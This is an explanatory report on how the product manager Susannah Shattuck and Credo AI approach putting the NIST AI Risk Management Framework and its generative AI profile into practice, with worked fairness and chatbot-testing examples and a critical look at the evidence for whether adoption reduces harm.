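# Susannah Shattuck on putting the NIST AI Risk Management Framework into practice

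## Who is Susannah Shattuck, and what does the NIST framework ask of an organization?

Susannah Shattuck is a product manager who has spent most of a career on software for building and overseeing AI systems. From 2021 to 2024, as head of product at Credo AI, Shattuck wrote and spoke about AI governance, the policies and processes by which an organization decides how to build, buy and use AI and who is accountable for the results. Much of that work concerned how companies can act on published frameworks. A prominent one is the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. NIST is an agency of the Commerce Department that writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. Private firms do not have to use the AI RMF just because NIST published it, and those that choose to must work out what its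 general statements mean for a particular chatbot or scoring model.

### Career and employer

Shattuck's interest in governance began at IBM, according to Credo AI's short biography, *Susannah Shattuck*. Shattuck worked there on the team that implemented Watson, IBM's line of AI products, and saw firsthand how machine learning projects go wrong. Shattuck then worked at X (the "moonshot" laboratory formerly called Google X) and at Arthur AI, which makes tools for monitoring machine learning models. The Org's *Susannah Shattuck*, a profile on a site of company organization charts, adds that Shattuck worked on detecting algorithmic bias at IBM and was director of product at Arthur.

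The same profile lists Shattuck's current job as senior product manager for AI data and governance at Google. It is the only source for that move, but the move fits with Credo AI (2025) advertising for a new head of product in October 2025.

Navrina Singh founded Credo AI in March 2020, according to her testimony to a House subcommittee (Singh, 2022, *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*). The company sells a software platform that businesses use to measure, monitor and manage the risks of their AI systems. Its customers range from small and medium-sized firms to very large corporations, according to her statement for a Senate forum (Singh, 2023, *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*). According to the 2025 advertisement, the platform covers rules and standards including the AI RMF, the European Union's AI Act and the international standard ISO 42001.

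### The public record

The list below separates what Shattuck signed alone, what Shattuck signed with others, and what Shattuck said aloud.

- September 15, 2021, co-signed: Credo AI (2021) sent NIST ten pages of comments on the planned framework. The full text is public.
- 2022, spoken: Shattuck, in *Building Responsible AI*, a talk at the Data Council conference, went through checks for each stage of product development. The slides and an abstract survive.
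- November 10, 2022, signed: Shattuck (2022), in *What Is AI Governance and Why Should You Care?*, offered a definition of the term. Full text.
- November 14, 2022, signed: Shattuck (2022), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI*, set out a four-step method for governing an AI system. Full text.
- February 14, 2023, spoken: Credo AI's *AI Risk Management 101* (2023) was a webinar on adopting the AI RMF, held less than three weeks after its release. The other speakers were Elham Tabassi of NIST, Amanda Muller of the defense contractor Northrop Grumman and Evi Fuelle of Credo AI. Event page only.
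- August 3, 2023, spoken: Credo AI's *AI Governance 101* (2023) was a webinar with Shattuck's colleague Lucas Stewart on why a company should begin with a register of its AI systems. Event page only.
- November 6, 2023, co-signed: Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023), in *Credo AI's Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference*, compared AI governance with data privacy. Full text.
- June 6, 2024, co-signed: Shattuck and Stewart (2024), in *Announcing the World's Largest GenAI Risk and Controls Library*, presented an addition to Credo AI's software that drew on a NIST draft about generative AI. Full text.
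- June 17, 2024, co-signed: Shattuck, Doria and Aldana (2024), in *What everyone is getting wrong about AI Governance*, argued that existing corporate processes cannot do the job. Full text.
- June 27, 2024, spoken: Credo AI's *How NIST Pioneered GenAI Controls* (2024) was a webinar with Martin Stanley, listed under the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Event page only.
- Undated, spoken: The AI with Maribel Lopez's *Responsible Ai and Governance with Credo AI* is a podcast interview by the technology analyst Maribel Lopez. A written summary accompanies the recording.

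Only the two November 2022 posts are continuous prose with Shattuck as the sole author, though both credit Ian Eisenberg and Catharina Doria as contributors. The event pages advertise webinars, so they are good evidence of the topic and speakers but not of what anyone said.

Credo AI earns money when companies adopt the kind of frameworks Shattuck explains, and the writing reflects this. Both 2022 posts end with an address for requesting a product demo. In the conference slides, Shattuck included Credo AI on a short list of tools for setting requirements, alongside standards from NIST and the engineers' association IEEE.

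The commercial interest matters most in the post of June 17, 2024, where Shattuck and colleagues ask whether a company can adapt its existing privacy, security or model-risk processes to govern AI. They say it cannot, and end by recommending Credo AI's platform. By contrast, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) recommends folding AI risk into an organization's wider risk management, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. The disagreement is limited, because Shattuck and colleagues also want AI governance connected to the tools a company already has. They also reasonably point out that a privacy program will not catch a language model's false statements. But the seller's view deserves somewhat less weight on whether a company needs to buy a separate product.

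### How NIST came to write the framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Under the text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, NIST had two years from January 1, 2021 to work with public and private organizations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress, not NIST, decided that the framework would be voluntary.

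NIST began drafting the framework on July 29, 2021 with a public request for information, which drew 106 sets of comments. It then published a concept paper in December (60 sets), a first draft in March 2022 (95) and a second in August (77). It also held three workshops. These figures come from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a slide presentation for the last workshop. According to NIST's web page for the project, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organizations contributed in all. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, a few weeks after the date set in the statute.

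Credo AI's comments arrived on September 15, 2021, the day the first round closed. The signers were Singh, Eisenberg (then a senior data scientist), Alan Davidson (an adviser on technology policy) and Shattuck (head of product). The document is the earliest item in the record with Shattuck's name on it, but it doesn't show who wrote which part.

Its main complaint is about language. Compliance officers, lawyers and ethicists cannot put their concerns in a form that engineers can act on, and the engineers' metrics mean little to them in return. Credo AI called translation between these groups "the single most important challenge facing AI right now", which is a large claim from a company whose business is that translation. The signatories also asked for audit trails running from a system's conception to its release. And they wanted NIST to cover five human matters that technical tools miss:

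- the decision where to use AI at all
- the choice of data
- the choice of evaluation criteria
- the diversity of the team
- the accountability of the individuals who make these decisions.

Much of this has a counterpart in the finished framework, including documentation throughout a system's life and decisions by diverse teams. NIST received 105 other submissions in the same round, so nobody can credit the overlap to Credo AI in particular. Credo AI also wanted NIST to establish a standard for holding individuals and organizations accountable for their decisions. NIST only called for clear roles and for executives to take responsibility, and it didn't say what should happen if they fail. The framework also contains no "requirements", a term Credo AI had used in its submission.

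### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be for individuals, groups, organizations, society or the environment. This is broader than the usual corporate notion of risk, which covers only harm to the company. NIST also treats AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that harm can come from how people use a system and the setting they use it in, as well as from faults in the software.

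The aim of managing risk is a trustworthy system, and NIST gives seven characteristics of one:

- valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades gracefully
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and know who answers for them
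- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means in context
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users address discrimination and unequal effects.

NIST regards validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trust. Accountability and transparency bear on all the other characteristics. The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST says that how to resolve such a conflict depends on the values at stake in the context, and it offers no formula. It says an organization should decide openly and be able to justify the result.

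### The four functions

The working part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, sorts risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function is divided into categories, which are divided further into a total of 72 subcategories across the framework. Each subcategory is a numbered outcome, phrased as something already true of a well-run organization. The wording below comes from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Suppose, for example, that a hospital is considering buying a tool that flags patients likely to deteriorate overnight.

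Govern covers the whole organization. Its 19 subcategories deal with policies, roles, training, leadership, outside feedback and suppliers. Govern 1.1 reads: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." The hospital would need to know which medical and privacy rules apply, keep an inventory of its AI systems, name the people who approve new ones, and have a plan for when a vendor's product fails.

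In Map, the organization establishes the context of one particular system. Map 1.1 begins with "intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses, context-specific laws, norms and expectations", which the organization should understand and write down. The hospital would ask which wards will use the tool, who will read the alerts, and what happens to a patient the tool misses. NIST expects this work to support a first decision on whether to go ahead, before testing begins.

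Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, before the system goes into use and regularly afterwards. Under Measure 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". NIST does not specify a metric or an acceptable result. The hospital might compare the rate of missed cases between groups of patients, but it must choose that comparison itself and decide how large a difference it will tolerate. Under Measure 1.1, an organization should also record the risks that it will not or cannot measure.

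Under the Manage function, an organization acts on the findings. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". It then ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It tells buyers and users about the remaining risk. It also needs a way to switch the system off and people responsible for doing so.

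### Why Govern comes first, and why there is no checklist

NIST calls Govern a cross-cutting function, and the other three depend on it. Under Map, an organization sets up human oversight in line with policies made under Govern. Under Measure, it consults outside experts as far as its risk tolerance requires, and its governing bodies help set that tolerance. Under Manage, it allocates money and staff as defined under Govern. A hospital that skipped Govern could still test its tool and get a figure for missed cases, but no one would have the authority to say the figure was too high. For this reason, NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map. Once a governance structure is in place, they may carry out the functions in any order, and should return to each as the system and its uses change.

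NIST also says that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist". One reason is that organizations and systems differ. A small company may use only a few subcategories where a large one applies all 72, and a low-risk system needs less work than a dangerous one. A more fundamental reason is that AI risk is hard to measure. According to NIST, there is no consensus on robust ways to measure it, organizations can oversimplify or game the metrics they have, and laboratory results may not hold in real use. A completed checklist would therefore show little beyond the existence of documents. NIST concedes that the framework alone will not change an organization's culture or provide the right incentives, and it left for later evaluation whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

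This openness is also why an organization cannot earn a NIST certificate. The audit firm I.S. Partners' *NIST AI RMF* states that the framework has no formal certification and that organizations can show adherence by assessing themselves. To certify something, an auditor needs fixed requirements that are either met or unmet. NIST provides a catalog of outcomes for users to select from and does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Its closest approach to a firm rule is that when risk is unacceptable, as when severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk. The organization still decides whether a risk is unacceptable. A company that advertises "compliance with the NIST AI RMF" is therefore reporting an assessment against criteria that it, or someone it hired, had to supply.

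To help organizations fill in the details, NIST publishes the Playbook, a voluntary online companion that gives background, suggested actions, questions to document and further reading for each subcategory. The Playbook's *Govern* chapter, for instance, suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory of AI systems and deciding which details to record about each system.

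## How does Shattuck turn a framework into requirements and decisions?

The Playbook suggests actions, but each organization still has to decide what a good result would be for its own system. Shattuck proposed a way to decide this in the two November 2022 posts. They appeared about ten weeks before the final AI RMF and do not mention it, although Shattuck writes about the need to "map, measure, and mitigate AI risk".

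### From goals to measurements

In the November 10 post, Shattuck's definition of AI governance stresses that everyone involved in building and using an AI system should coordinate to collect the right data with the right tools and make better decisions. She compares this to a commercial flight, which needs a plane, a crew, tools and data, but also someone to decide which checks come before takeoff and when the plane is ready. She chose aviation because nobody can undo a crash, so trial and error is a poor way to learn.

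Shattuck also notes that the comparison has limits, because AI is less well understood than aviation, which has decades of knowledge behind it. AI systems also vary in purpose, whereas the purpose of a flight is clear. AI governance therefore has to rely less on hard rules and fit the goals of the particular system.

Shattuck calls the work of fitting the framework "operationalization". It means taking an abstract goal, such as a fair and transparent system, and defining the measurements and actions that would achieve it. Shattuck likens this to setting KPIs (key performance indicators), which businesses use to judge their progress. A call center that wants satisfied customers might track average call length, then discover that staff are hanging up on people with difficult problems. Shattuck similarly warns that an indicator can miss something important about the goal, and that people may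 notice only later and should then change the indicator.

### The four steps

In the November 14 post, Shattuck divides governance into alignment, assessment, translation and mitigation. An organization takes these steps in order and repeats them.

In the alignment step, people agree on requirements for the system. Some are technical, such as a minimum level of performance or a limit on how far results may differ between groups. Others concern process, such as the documents that developers must produce at each stage. Writing the requirements takes both engineers, who know what they can measure, and lawyers, ethicists and business staff, who know what matters in the setting. Shattuck considers alignment one of the hardest steps, partly because it needs so many kinds of expertise and partly because most uses of AI have no accepted benchmark for how fair a system must be or how detailed its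 explanations should be.

The development team does most of the assessment, testing the model and its data against the requirements and collecting the results as evidence. Shattuck thought engineers already had plenty of tools for measuring bias, explainability and drift (changes in data or behavior over time). These tools cover only part of the assessment. Someone also has to review the team's early analysis of harms and benefits, and check whether users can get documentation about the model and its data and whether the people affected can understand the system's explanations.

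During translation, technical, legal, business and ethics experts turn this evidence into what Shattuck calls "governance artifacts", which decision-makers can use. An internal team may want a dashboard of passed and failed requirements, a regulator may want a plain-language report, and a legal department may need a certified audit. Translation is difficult because no single document will suit every reader, and a business owner may not know what a precision of 0.96 or a demographic parity ratio of 0.82 means.

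Mitigation is the step where people act on what they have learned. Engineers might retrain a model on more balanced data or on examples designed to fool it. Other staff might add ways for users to report errors or for people to challenge decisions. The obstacle at this step is coordination, since no one group can deal with all of a system's risks.

### Two kinds of fairness

Shattuck mentions the ratio of 0.82 without working through a case. Suppose that a hiring model screens 100 women and 100 men, and selects 41 of the women and 50 of the men. The demographic parity ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

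0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82

A head of recruitment could do little with that number alone. It would help to know that, from groups of equal size, the model selects 82 women for every 100 men, and that it would have had to select nine more women to treat the groups equally. The recruiter also needs to know whether "selected" means getting an interview or a job, whether the applicants had similar qualifications, and what the company could do about the gap.

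A gap can also arise by chance. If a model selected women and men at the same underlying rate, samples of 100 each would still show a gap of nine or more people over a fifth of the time. With 1,000 of each, a gap of the same proportion would almost never occur by chance. A reviewer who sees only "0.82" cannot tell which sample size it came from.

Whether 0.82 is acceptable depends on the requirement the company set during alignment. The model passes if the minimum is 0.80 but fails if it is 0.90, which would require selecting at least 45 women. The company can't settle on a threshold by calculation alone, because the choice depends on the law and on how much inequality it is prepared to defend. Timing also matters, because a team that waits for the test result can pick a threshold its model already meets. NIST agrees that people must use judgment in choosing both metrics and thresholds.

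Shattuck's other example is a system that detects cancer. For hiring, Shattuck suggests that fairness may mean similar outcomes for different groups. That measure would be meaningless for breast cancer, because the disease is much more common in women. A system that detects it needs to perform equally well for each group.

An invented example shows the difference. A clinic examines 1,000 women and 1,000 men, of whom 100 women and 10 men have breast cancer. The system finds 90 of the women's cancers and 9 of the men's, with no false alarms. It flags 9% of the women and 0.9% of the men, a ratio of 0.10, but it finds 90% of the cancers in both groups. To flag as many men as women, it would have to flag 81 more men, at least 80 of whom don't have breast cancer.

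Now suppose that the system finds only 5 of the men's 10 cancers. This is unfair to the men, but the clinic could miss it by choosing the wrong measure of performance. The system has classified 99.0% of the women correctly and 99.5% of the men, whose figure is high because nearly all of them are healthy. Judged by simple accuracy, the men seem better served. Shattuck asks for a system that is "as accurate as possible" for every group, but a team would still have to decide during alignment what accuracy means.

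### How the steps compare with NIST's functions

This table's pairing of the four steps with the functions of the AI RMF is an interpretation of the two texts. Neither Shattuck nor NIST proposed it.

| Shattuck's step | Closest part of the AI RMF | What NIST adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Map 1.5 (risk tolerance) and 1.6 (system requirements), Measure 1.1 (choice of metrics) | An early decision on whether to use AI at all |
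| Assessment | Measure 2 (evaluation) | Assessors who did not build the system (Measure 1.3) |
| Translation | No function of its own; parts of Map 2.2 and Measure 4.2 | Little beyond general calls for useful documentation and expert input |
| Mitigation | Manage | Non-AI alternatives (Manage 2.1) and a way to switch the system off (Manage 2.4) |

Shattuck's most useful addition is translation, a separate step that makes someone responsible for explaining results. NIST wants documentation that helps people make decisions, but spreads the idea over several subcategories. Without a translation step, a company could test its hiring model for bias, file the figure of 0.82 and satisfy the wording of Measure 2.11 even if no executive understood the result.

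The steps are weaker on who has the authority to decide, which NIST covers under Govern. Suppose the recruiters want a threshold of 0.80 and the company's lawyers want 0.90. Shattuck says they need to work together but gives no rule for settling a disagreement. Under Govern 2.1 and 2.3, the company would have documented who is responsible for what, and its executives would be accountable for the decision. Shattuck's definition of governance is broad enough to include the rest of Govern, such as staff training and the safe retirement of old systems, but the four steps deal with one system at a time, and she largely takes the surrounding organization for granted.

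### The webinar and the policy packs

Shattuck discussed the subject again in the February 2023 webinar with Elham Tabassi of NIST and Amanda Muller of Northrop Grumman. Credo AI said the speakers would cover tools to "accelerate and demonstrate adoption".

A later, unsigned Credo AI post quotes two of the speakers but not Shattuck. Tabassi said, "If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it." Muller said that Northrop Grumman used AI in areas such as unmanned vehicles and target recognition, and that the framework gave it a "foundation of what to do". Muller also credited Credo AI with helping to set up Northrop Grumman's governance, so this is partly a customer's testimonial. The post dates Muller's remarks to February 2, but the event page gives February 14.

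Credo AI wrote the post after NIST released the full Playbook in March 2023. Drawing on its work with clients, it names four obstacles to using the AI RMF:

- Roles are unclear. Companies need to know who should carry out each part of the framework, and who should review the work.
- There is too little guidance for specific uses, so companies have to do a lot of interpretation.
- Expertise is scarce. A company needs people who know its industry and people who know responsible AI.
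- There are no templates. A program manager who has never dealt with the social risks of AI may not know what a good answer looks like.

NIST encourages organizations to write "profiles", which are versions of the framework for a particular use such as hiring. It doesn't prescribe a template for them because it wants to allow flexibility.

Credo AI encoded laws, standards and frameworks in its software as "policy packs", which are sets of requirements to meet with evidence. The packs for the AI RMF take each use of AI through Map, Measure and Manage. They help a company collect technical results and documents, track its progress, and have people review the system at critical stages.

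The post does not list Govern among the functions the packs cover. This gap matters because unclear roles are largely a Govern problem. Software can record that a manager approved a hiring model, but the company has to give that manager the power to reject it. On its product page, Credo AI promises that the policy pack will "reduce overall AI risk exposure", but it gives no data to support this.

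### Are these the real obstacles?

Credo AI sells help with every problem on its list, so the list needs checking against other sources. The shortage of expertise has the broadest support. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the main obstacles to responsible AI were gaps in knowledge (59%), tight budgets (48%) and regulatory uncertainty (41%). McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organizations, put knowledge and training gaps at nearly 60%, up from about 50% a year earlier. These figures may not be independent, since AI News describes a survey that the AI Index and McKinsey conducted together. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that 49% of respondents to a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had a similar complaint. But IAPP produced the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) with Credo AI, so it is not an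 independent source.

Training was also one of four themes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a white paper from a workshop that the university held with NIST in July 2023. The other themes were the social setting of AI systems, the involvement of affected people, and rules for government purchasing. The purchasing theme includes an obstacle missing from Credo AI's list. City employees noticed that a tool for prioritizing road repairs tended to favor wealthy neighborhoods, but its developers would not share their code. A buyer in that position may be able to measure a disparity but not find its cause. The workshop gathered cases and opinions but did not measure how common such problems are.

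A closer look inside one company comes from Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*. The authors, from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH, studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. They chose widely used or high-risk algorithms from some of these units, interviewed staff, collected written answers and reviewed documents. The project ran from June 2024 to May 2025 and had four main findings:

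- Business units varied greatly in how far they followed the central principles, which were often only advisory.
- Teams had tools for testing fairness and explainability, but struggled to connect them to the principles. One typical question was "Which RAI metrics matter for this use case?" (RAI is responsible AI.)
- Practices differed between regions and between functions such as marketing and forecasting.
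- Responsibility for risks was fragmented, often with no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project.

This is good support for Shattuck's view that alignment is hard and for Credo AI's complaints about roles and specific uses. The hiring and cancer examples raise almost the same question about metrics. However, the researchers studied only one company, and they looked at responsible AI in general rather than adoption of the AI RMF.

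*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) suggests that expertise and clear roles would not be enough. In the study, the language model GPT-5.5 played four people at a lender: a top executive, a business-line executive, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system. Each applied the AI RMF to three problems, involving either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant for loan officers. A language model graded the 120 answers. All 120 showed a full understanding of the role and of who was responsible for what, but only 57 earned full marks for making governance useful to the wider organization, and only 22 for plausibly reducing risk.

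The difference was mostly in authority. All 30 answers from the top executive met the standard for useful governance, compared with 3 of 30 from the system owner, who may see a problem first but cannot order a change. Govern is supposed to fill this gap, but Shattuck's steps leave it open. The study also gives some support to translation, because an answer did well only if people at another level could learn from it why a finding mattered and what to do next.

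However, the employees in the study were simulated and unusually well informed. The results therefore suggest that authority may remain a problem even when employees know enough, but they can't show that ignorance is unimportant in real companies. McKinsey's survey also suggests that authority matters. Organizations with clear ownership of responsible AI scored 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, while those without it scored 1.8. But the scale partly measures governance, so some of that difference may result from how maturity is scored.

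The results also varied with the type of problem. When the problem was an apparent disparity between groups of borrowers, which resembles the hiring example, 28 of 40 answers led to useful governance and 12 plausibly reduced the risk. When loan officers had begun to rely too heavily on the language-model assistant, none of the 20 answers plausibly reduced the risk. Shattuck's method is easiest to follow when a team can express the problem as a ratio and set a limit for it, but it is harder to write a requirement for how much a person should trust an assistant.

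On benchmarks and templates, Shattuck predicted in 2022 that organizations would converge on good practice if they published what they measured and why. This has only partly happened. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, there is still no standardized data for tracking progress in fairness, privacy or explainability. Finance has gone further. *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a version of the AI RMF from the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, with 230 control objectives and examples of suitable controls and evidence. Even this version applies to a financial institution as a whole and does not prescribe what to do for an individual use of AI.

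### Does adoption reduce harm?

Counting the framework's users is easier than finding out what it does for them. In IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), 42% of organizations used the AI RMF to manage AI risk. In the 2026 AI Index, 33% said it influenced their responsible AI practices. The questions were different, so the figures do not show a decline.

None of these studies measures whether organizations that adopt the AI RMF go on to cause less harm. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues had no direct access to the systems' code or data. The 22 successes in the simulation are a language model's judgments about hypothetical plans. The surveys rely on companies' own reports, and the benefits IAPP highlights from the AI Index, such as better business outcomes, are respondents' perceptions.

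The available trends are not encouraging, but they prove little. In McKinsey's survey, average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, while the share of organizations reporting an AI incident stayed at about 8%. In the AI Index, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, while recorded incidents worldwide rose from 233 to 362. Greater use of AI, or more press coverage of its failures, could explain that rise even if the policies work. A proper test would follow similar systems over time, such as hiring models at companies that did and did not adopt the framework, and compare how many people each model wrongly rejected.

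NIST has not claimed to have such evidence. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) encourages users to check for themselves whether the framework has helped. It lists nine benefits they can expect, including clearer decisions on whether to proceed, better information sharing and more capacity for testing. All nine concern an organization's processes, knowledge or culture, and none is a reduction in harm. NIST's roadmap for the framework still includes measuring its effectiveness among the top priorities, along with case studies and guidance on setting risk tolerances. NIST is also preparing a revised version of the framework.

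## How do generative AI risks become concrete controls?

Shattuck's 2022 examples, a hiring model and a cancer detector, sort people into groups, so a team can count the mistakes. Generative AI produces text, images and other content, and a chatbot can give a wrong answer to a question nobody thought to test.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, and NIST wrote it. NIST published a draft on April 29, 2024, and the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (the GenAI Profile), on July 26.

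### Twelve risks and 212 actions

NIST lists 12 risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

- weapons information: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence, often called "hallucination"
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy: systems that leak personal information or correctly infer it
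- environmental impacts: the energy and other resources that models consume
- harmful bias and homogenization: stereotypes, worse performance for some groups, or outputs that are too alike
- human-AI configuration: people who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it
- information integrity: cheap production of false or misleading material
- information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems
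- intellectual property: copying of protected work or exposure of trade secrets
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children
- value chain and component integration: models and data from other firms that a buyer cannot trace or check.

NIST kept to risks for which there was evidence at the time and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems.

Each suggested action has an ID that shows which AI RMF subcategory it belongs to. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on matching the amount of risk management to an organization's risk tolerance. Labels beside each action show which risks it addresses. The final text has 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The other 23 have none because NIST's public working group focused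 on governance, testing before release, the origin of digital content and the disclosure of incidents. Those 23 can still be relevant to generative AI, since the original framework and the Playbook still apply to it.

The draft had 13 risks and more than 400 actions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. The final version has 12 risks and "just over 200 actions", according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The difference matters for Credo AI because it built on the draft.

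### The controls library

Credo AI belonged to the working group, which had more than 2,500 members, and commented on the draft. In *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*, Gamboa (2024) summarized the company's requests that NIST break the actions into achievable steps, define the evidence for each, and separate actions for a whole organization from those for one system. The final Profile still does not define evidence, and some of its actions require a lot of work. For example, GV-6.1-009 covers vendor checks for intellectual property, privacy, security "and other risks".

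On June 6, two days after those comments, Shattuck and Stewart announced an expansion of Credo AI's library of risk scenarios and controls. A risk scenario describes one specific way an AI system could cause harm. A control is a measure that reduces the risk and leaves evidence that someone carried it out. Credo AI's software recommends both for each use case a customer registers.

Shattuck and Stewart reported over 400 new controls for generative AI, which brought the library to "nearly 700 AI Risk Scenarios and corresponding controls". It is unclear whether that figure includes the controls or only the scenarios. The company calls the library the "world's largest", but the announcement doesn't compare it with any other.

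The number of new controls is close to the number of actions in the draft, so Credo AI may have converted them roughly one for one. If so, seven weeks later NIST dropped or merged about half of the actions behind those controls. Customers who had adopted the library in June would then have needed to know which controls still matched NIST's advice.

Credo AI also advertised a June 27 webinar with Shattuck and Martin Stanley, one of the staff and guest researchers NIST thanks for contributing to the Profile. The advertised topics were an overview of the draft, how it applies to high-risk uses, and why to manage risk at the level of the use case.

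### Why the use case?

Shattuck's central argument about generative AI is that a company should attach its requirements to the use case (where, how and why it uses a model), and not only to the model. In the June 17 post, Shattuck and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. One company might use it to help employees search internal documents, while another might build it into an application that helps doctors make a diagnosis. A wrong answer could waste a few minutes of an employee's time in the first case, but could harm a patient in the second. If a company approved GPT-4 without specifying the use case, its staff would not know what to test.

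Gamboa and colleagues, including Shattuck, had made the same point about face recognition in November 2023. A model that unlocks phones is fairly low-risk, but the same model used in police surveillance threatens civil liberties.

The argument matters more now that companies buy general-purpose models. When a company trained its own model for one purpose, reviewing the model was nearly the same as reviewing its use. A company that buys a model has little say over its training, so it has to focus on how it uses the model.

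Sorting by use case also lets a company focus its effort on the riskiest uses. Shattuck and Stewart compare low-risk uses to cars on a freeway, which should drive at full speed, and high-risk ones to trucks, which need a weigh station. According to the summary of her interview on The AI with Maribel Lopez, Shattuck said that a company cannot eliminate every risk and that a good strategy allows low-risk uses.

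NIST largely agrees. Under MG-3.1-003, a company should reassess another firm's model before putting it to a use the initial tests did not cover. Under MP-4.1-008, it should set up a way to detect when people start using a system in a new domain. Low-risk uses need this monitoring too, because employees might start asking the document search tool whether they can lawfully dismiss someone, and nobody would have reviewed that use. A company also cannot review a use it doesn't know about, and Credo AI warned on its webinar page that employees' unapproved use of AI was growing fast.

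Some risks, however, affect more than one use case. If an attacker has tampered with a model's training data, every application built on the model is affected, and a company with 50 use cases should not have to investigate the problem 50 times. When many lenders or employers rely on the same model, they can also all make the same mistake. NIST calls this "algorithmic monoculture", and a company would not find it by reviewing its own use cases. Shattuck and colleagues account for flaws in a shared model, since they want companies to keep records of models and datasets as well as use cases, but they do not discuss monoculture.

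### From a risk to a piece of evidence

Shattuck and Stewart mention an insurance company's chatbot, whose risks would vary with the policy, the claim and the customer, but they don't work through the example. The table below works through it, and the items marked "invented" are not from NIST or Credo AI.

| Step | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | A home insurer's chatbot answers customers' questions about what their policies cover | Shattuck and Stewart's chatbot; details invented |
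| Risk scenario | The chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers flooding, so the customer does not buy flood insurance | Invented |
| Risk in the Profile | Confabulation | NIST |
| Suggested action | GV-1.3-002: set minimum thresholds for performance and review them when deciding whether to deploy | NIST |
| Control | The chatbot must quote the policy clause it relies on, and pass the customer to an employee if it finds none | Invented |
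| Test | 300 typical questions, with correct answers agreed by coverage specialists | Invented |
| Pass mark | No false statements about coverage | Invented |
| Evidence | The questions, the chatbot's answers, the specialists' marks and a signed decision | Invented |
| Who decides | The head of claims, whom the insurer names before the test | Invented |

The pass mark looks strict, but 300 questions is a small sample. Suppose the insurer will accept false statements in fewer than 1% of answers. A chatbot that is wrong exactly 1% of the time would get through the test without an error about 5% of the time:

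0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, if the questions resemble those customers ask. If the insurer allowed one error, the same chatbot would pass about 20% of the time, even though one error in 300 is an observed rate of only 0.33%.

Someone still has to choose the 1% error rate. If customers asked 50,000 coverage questions a month, it would mean 500 wrong answers. The same rate might be fine for a chatbot that only gives office hours, which is a practical reason to set requirements by use case. The insurer also needs to set a minimum share of questions that the chatbot must answer itself. Otherwise, a useless chatbot could meet the pass mark by referring every customer to an employee.

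The Profile has actions for much of this process, but the insurer has to supply the numbers. Under MP-2.3-001, it would compare the chatbot's output with answers known to be correct. Under MS-2.3-003, it would share the test results with people authorized to approve a release, though NIST does not specify who they should be. Under MG-4.1-002, it would keep checking for confabulation after release, for instance by having specialists mark a fresh sample of answers each month.

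NIST's risk labels are an imperfect guide to these actions. NIST put the "Confabulation" label on 18 of them, but not on MP-2.3-001, which it labeled "Information Integrity". A company that filtered the list for "Confabulation" would miss the action that best fits the test. People or software that can match actions to a use case would therefore be useful.

### Can a company adapt the processes it already has?

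Shattuck and colleagues argue that existing programs are not enough for AI, mainly because privacy programs deal with data and model-risk programs deal with the technical soundness of models, so neither covers the use case. They add that model-risk programs often assume full control over how a model is built, and cannot set different requirements for the same model in different uses. Existing programs also lack AI-specific content, such as controls for output that infringes copyright.

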